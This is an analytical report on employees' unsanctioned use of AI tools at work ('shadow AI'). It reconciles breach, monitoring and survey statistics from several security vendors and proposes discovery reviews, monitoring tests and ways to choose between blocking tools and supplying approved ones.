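The most quoted figure comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, examined 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an article on the results, reports that 43% of these organisations had incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier.

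Press accounts disagree on whether the 43% is a share of security incidents (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) or of all breaches (Callahan, *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, 2026). The earlier figure, 20%, comes from a question in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Ponemon asked whether the organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and 20% answered yes, 69% answered no and 11% were unsure. IBM also describes this 20% as a share of breaches, which may have started the confusion.

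If Ponemon asked the same question in 2026, about 259 of the 602 organisations had experienced at least one shadow AI incident, which was not necessarily the breach that brought them into the study. Of the shadow AI incidents, 49% caused data loss or compromise, so about 21% of the sample had data lost or compromised this way, compared with about 9% a year earlier. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so these figures do not apply to companies in general.

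Respondents who were unsure in 2025 can't explain the whole rise from 20% to 43%, because the earlier figure would have been 31% even if all of them had had an incident. But ComplexDiscovery points out that Ponemon studies a different set of organisations each year and doesn't choose them at random. Respondents may also have become more likely to describe an ordinary data leak as shadow AI once the term was widely known.

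In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Of these roughly 126 organisations, 92% (about 116) lacked proper access controls, a figure that does not measure shadow AI.

The 92% is less striking when compared with the whole sample, in which only 40% of organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. If IBM defined controls the same way for both figures, about half of the organisations without an attack on their AI also lacked them. The remaining gap may be real, but investigators are also more likely to notice missing controls after an attack.

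IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) lists compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs and badly configured cloud services as the most common causes of these attacks, at 27% each. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, gives a figure of about one in five for such entry points, perhaps confusing it with the share of organisations attacked.

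The table converts the main figures to shares of the whole sample.

| IBM's figure for 2026 | Organisations it covers | Approximate share of all 602 |
|---|---|---|
| 43% had a shadow AI incident | All | 43% |
| 92% lacked proper AI access controls | Those whose AI models or applications were attacked | 19% |
| 68% had no finished AI policy | Probably all | 68% |
| 29% regularly checked for unapproved AI | Probably those with a finished policy | 9% |

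Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies the 68% figure only to organisations with an AI-related incident. ComplexDiscovery applies it to the whole sample. The second reading is more likely to be right because the equivalent figure in IBM's 2025 report covered all organisations.

The last row matters most for exercises. ComplexDiscovery also treats the 29% as a share of the whole sample, but IBM's equivalent figure in 2025, 34%, covered only organisations with AI policies. If the 2026 figure does too, fewer than one in ten breached organisations regularly look for unapproved AI.

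### What monitoring software records

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software raises an alert when sensitive material seems to be leaving a company by an untrusted route. Hylender, Langlois and colleagues (2026) analysed such alerts for 2025 in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious action by staff, and its share of alerts had quadrupled in a year. It now seems to account for about a fifth of alerts, judging by the sample sizes given with the report's charts (858,440 alerts about generative AI tools and 4.28 million alerts overall).

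Staff most often sent source code to these tools, and 3.2% of alerts involved research or technical documents. But an alert does not mean that anyone misused the data. The number of alerts also rises when a company starts monitoring more AI sites, so some of the increase may reflect better monitoring.

Hylender and colleagues also found that 67% of people using AI on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of employees who regularly used AI rose from 15% to 45%. If the account figures apply equally to regular users, the number using non-corporate accounts rose from about 11 to 30 per 100 employees.

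LayerX counted conversations instead of people, and found that 47% took place through personal accounts. This is compatible with Verizon's 67%. If 67 of 100 users each had ten conversations on personal accounts, and the other 33 each had 23 on company accounts, personal accounts would have 67% of the users but about 47% of the conversations.

The two sources differ more on how many people use AI regularly. Hylender and colleagues count anyone who opens an AI service at least once every 15 days, which gives 45% of employees. LayerX reports that 18% use AI weekly and 30% monthly, so its 15-day figure should fall between those. The companies in the two datasets may differ, and opening a site is a looser test than having a conversation with a chatbot.

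LayerX also found sensitive data in 6.5% of conversations. Users averaged 36 conversations each, about two of which contained sensitive data, although a small group of heavy users raises the average. Personal data, which includes names and email addresses, appeared in 5.8% of conversations, while financial data and technical secrets each appeared in about 1%. Many of the sensitive conversations may therefore have contained little more than a colleague's contact details.

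Using a personal AI account at work does not prove that company data left the company. An employee may use one to plan a holiday, and some employers allow personal accounts for harmless tasks. Monitoring data can show which account someone used, but whether that use was unsanctioned depends on the company's rules.

### What security leaders report

In a survey published in November 2026 by the security company BlackFog, 47% of security leaders said their organisation had experienced sensitive data exposure through an AI tool. Coker (2026) reports in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* that 77% of these incidents involved a tool the organisation had approved, so the 47% mostly reflects the use of approved AI. If the typical affected organisation had one incident, only about 11% of respondents had an exposure that involved no approved tool.

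Approved tools could account for 77% of the incidents and still be safer per use than unapproved ones, for example if they made up 90% of AI use at these organisations. Companies are also more likely to notice an exposure through an approved tool, because they have access to its records. Only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so respondents probably missed many incidents.

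In the same survey, 56% said that AI agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how many agents staff had installed or whether the company had approved them. LayerX found that only 0.16% of users had used an AI connector, but those users had an average of 4.5 each, so they may create a disproportionately large share of the risk.

In BlackFog's survey, 98% of respondents had an AI usage policy, while only 32% of the breached organisations in IBM's study had a finished AI governance policy. Breached organisations may be worse prepared, but the difference in wording probably explains more of the gap. A usage policy can be a single page of rules on what staff must not type into a chatbot, while IBM asked about policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use. Among BlackFog's respondents, 35% had written rules on what staff must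 not enter into AI tools but no technical means of enforcing them.

### Sellers and shared data

Each of these figures comes from a company that sells security products or services. LayerX sells browser controls, and IBM sells the identity and encryption products that its study associates with lower breach costs. BlackFog's shadow AI products appear on the same page as its survey announcement, *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (McCague, 2026). Each company therefore has a reason to choose broad definitions and alarming headlines, though this doesn't make the numbers false.

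The sources also overlap. Akamai has bought LayerX, and Akamai's report reuses LayerX's data. Verizon lists both companies as contributors. LayerX's 2025 browser report found that 71.6% of access to AI tools was through non-corporate accounts, and LayerX presents this figure as corroborating Verizon's data. Verizon's figure for that year was 72%, although it described this as a share of users. Verizon doesn't state which contributor supplied the number, but the two figures could easily be the same measurement.

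Sales pressure encourages vendors to make the problem look larger, but monitoring also misses some use. For example, software on company computers cannot detect an employee photographing a document with a personal phone. Actual unsanctioned use could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures, and a company that needs a figure for its own staff will have to measure it.

### Exercises that companies can run

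In a discovery review, a team compares the company's list of approved AI tools with signs of what staff use. ComplexDiscovery suggests looking at network traffic, browser records, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Akamai's checklist adds desktop applications, programming tools and browser extensions, and covers personal accounts as well as unfamiliar products.

A search for unapproved AI tools has to include lesser-known products. In LayerX's data, more than 20% of employees on average used each of the top four AI applications, but use fell below 5% after the tenth and almost to zero by the thirtieth. A review limited to the top ten would cover most use but miss specialist tools that handle contracts, recordings or code for a small team.

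Two separate searches can show roughly how many tools remain hidden. Suppose browser records reveal 40 tools and an anonymous staff questionnaire reveals 30, with 20 on both lists. The questionnaire found half of the tools in the browser records, so if it also found half of all the tools in use, the total is about 60. The two searches found 50 between them, which leaves about ten undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same tools, as they might with those on personal phones.

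A tabletop exercise can start from a real mistake. Akamai describes how a US government official put internal documents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency into public AI infrastructure during routine work. Participants could discuss who would contact the supplier, whether it could delete the material, and whom the law requires the company to tell. ComplexDiscovery raises a related problem, which is that a company in a legal dispute may have to preserve relevant records but cannot preserve those in a system it doesn't know about.

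A tester can check whether monitoring works by entering invented customer records into a public chatbot from a company computer, then recording whether an alert appeared, how long it took and whether anybody responded. Akamai warns that older data loss prevention software was designed for whole files and handles copied text and screenshots less well, so the check should cover all three. Software that matches fixed patterns gives the same result for the same text every time, so testers learn more by varying the records than by repeating them.

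Akamai and ComplexDiscovery give advice but no results from companies that followed it. Baker Donelson, a law firm that runs tabletop exercises for clients, recommends holding them regularly but does not report whether they worked. Useful results would include the number of tools a review found that were not in the inventory, the share of test uploads that monitoring detected, and both figures six months later.

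### Privacy and staff trust

Akamai recommends that companies inspect prompts, responses, uploads and copied text in real time, and pay most attention to "AI power users". LayerX gives similar advice because the most active 5% of users have at least 144 conversations each, while half have 12 or fewer. Focusing on heavy users is an efficient way to find sensitive data, but it singles people out for using AI a lot, and many of them may have their manager's encouragement.

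Content inspection also intrudes on privacy. If nearly half of conversations take place on personal accounts, the company's software will probably record employees' questions about their health, money or job prospects. A discovery review needs only the names of the services and the number of people using each, and the team can delete the underlying records once it has compiled this inventory.

Staff who expect punishment can easily avoid detection by using their own phones. The company would then detect less unsanctioned use even though its data was still going to the same chatbots. None of the surveys and monitoring studies discussed here measured staff trust, so the size of this effect is unknown. The risk is still a good reason to tell employees in advance what the review will collect and that it will not lead to punishment.

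Most people who break the rules probably just want to finish their work. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the breaches that Hylender and colleagues classed as misuse of access, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. LayerX argues that shadow AI has the same cause. In a study for the insider-risk company DTEX, Ponemon counted uploads to unapproved tools and the use of AI notetakers among non-malicious incidents, according to NetSec.news' *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses*.

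### Whether an exercise changes behaviour

There appears to be no published trial of whether an exercise on unapproved AI tools changes what staff do. The nearest good evidence is on phishing training, in which companies send staff simulated phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method at University of California San Diego Health. The trial sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, and compared groups given different kinds of lesson with a group given none.

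Training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average, so a company would have to train about 59 people to prevent one failure per campaign. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to fail. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson that appeared after they clicked.

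The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for the least successful message, and about 30% fell for the most successful. Similarly, the pressure of a particular task may affect whether staff use unapproved AI tools more than a reminder of the rules does.

The comparison with phishing training is good evidence against expecting much from a short lesson about chatbots, since busy employees are likely to skip that too. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be, because a phishing victim is tricked, while someone who pastes a report into a chatbot usually does so deliberately and saves time. Training might work better for AI use because employees who know the rule can follow it without having to spot a trick, or worse because following it means giving up something useful.

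The trial also tested lessons for individuals, whereas a discovery review or an upload check informs the company. The company can then reduce risk without changing anyone's attitude by fixing its monitoring, removing an extension or buying a tool that staff need.

### Blocking tools or supplying approved ones

Blocking a tool works immediately and doesn't depend on staff remembering a rule. It makes most sense for high-risk tools with little business use. In LayerX's data, 12.6% of DeepSeek conversations contained sensitive material, the highest rate of any platform, and almost all use was through personal accounts. Only 0.4% of users had used DeepSeek, so blocking it would affect few people.

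LayerX and Akamai reply that blocking is unrealistic, because staff use too many tools and will find another. Both sell the alternative, software that checks what people enter and stops only the risky parts. LayerX's own figures partly undermine the argument. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot account for 79% of conversations, so a company could cover most of the use by controlling a handful of products. The stronger objection to blocking is that a complete block on ChatGPT would also stop the 38% of its conversations that take place on company accounts. A company can avoid this by blocking only personal accounts, if it has software that can tell the two apart. In BlackFog's survey, only 54% of security leaders said they could block or restrict unsanctioned tools.

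If employees use unapproved AI tools because they need summaries, supplying a good approved summariser removes most of their reason to do so and puts the data under a contract. In LayerX's data, 91% of Microsoft 365 Copilot conversations were on company accounts, and 3.7% contained sensitive data, compared with 8.4% of ChatGPT conversations.

These figures don't prove that supplying Copilot caused the difference. Microsoft designed the product for company accounts, so a high share is expected, and employees may use it for different work. Nearly 30% of users had more than one AI assistant, which suggests that an approved tool doesn't always replace an unapproved one. People also expose sensitive data through approved tools, as BlackFog's 77% indicates. An approved assistant with access to company files also needs testing for prompt injection and excess permissions, which a chatbot on a separate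 website may not need.

Blocking unapproved AI tools and supplying an approved one work better together than either does alone, because staff have a reason to evade a block if they have no alternative, and an approved tool doesn't change old habits if the others are still available. A sensible order is to run a discovery review, supply a tool that does what staff were using the others for, and then block personal accounts on the main chatbots.

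A company with enough departments could also test whether providing an approved tool reduces unapproved use. It could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of the departments first, then compare the number of conversations on personal accounts in the two halves after three months. An anonymous questionnaire about phone use would help to show whether unapproved use had stopped or only moved to phones.
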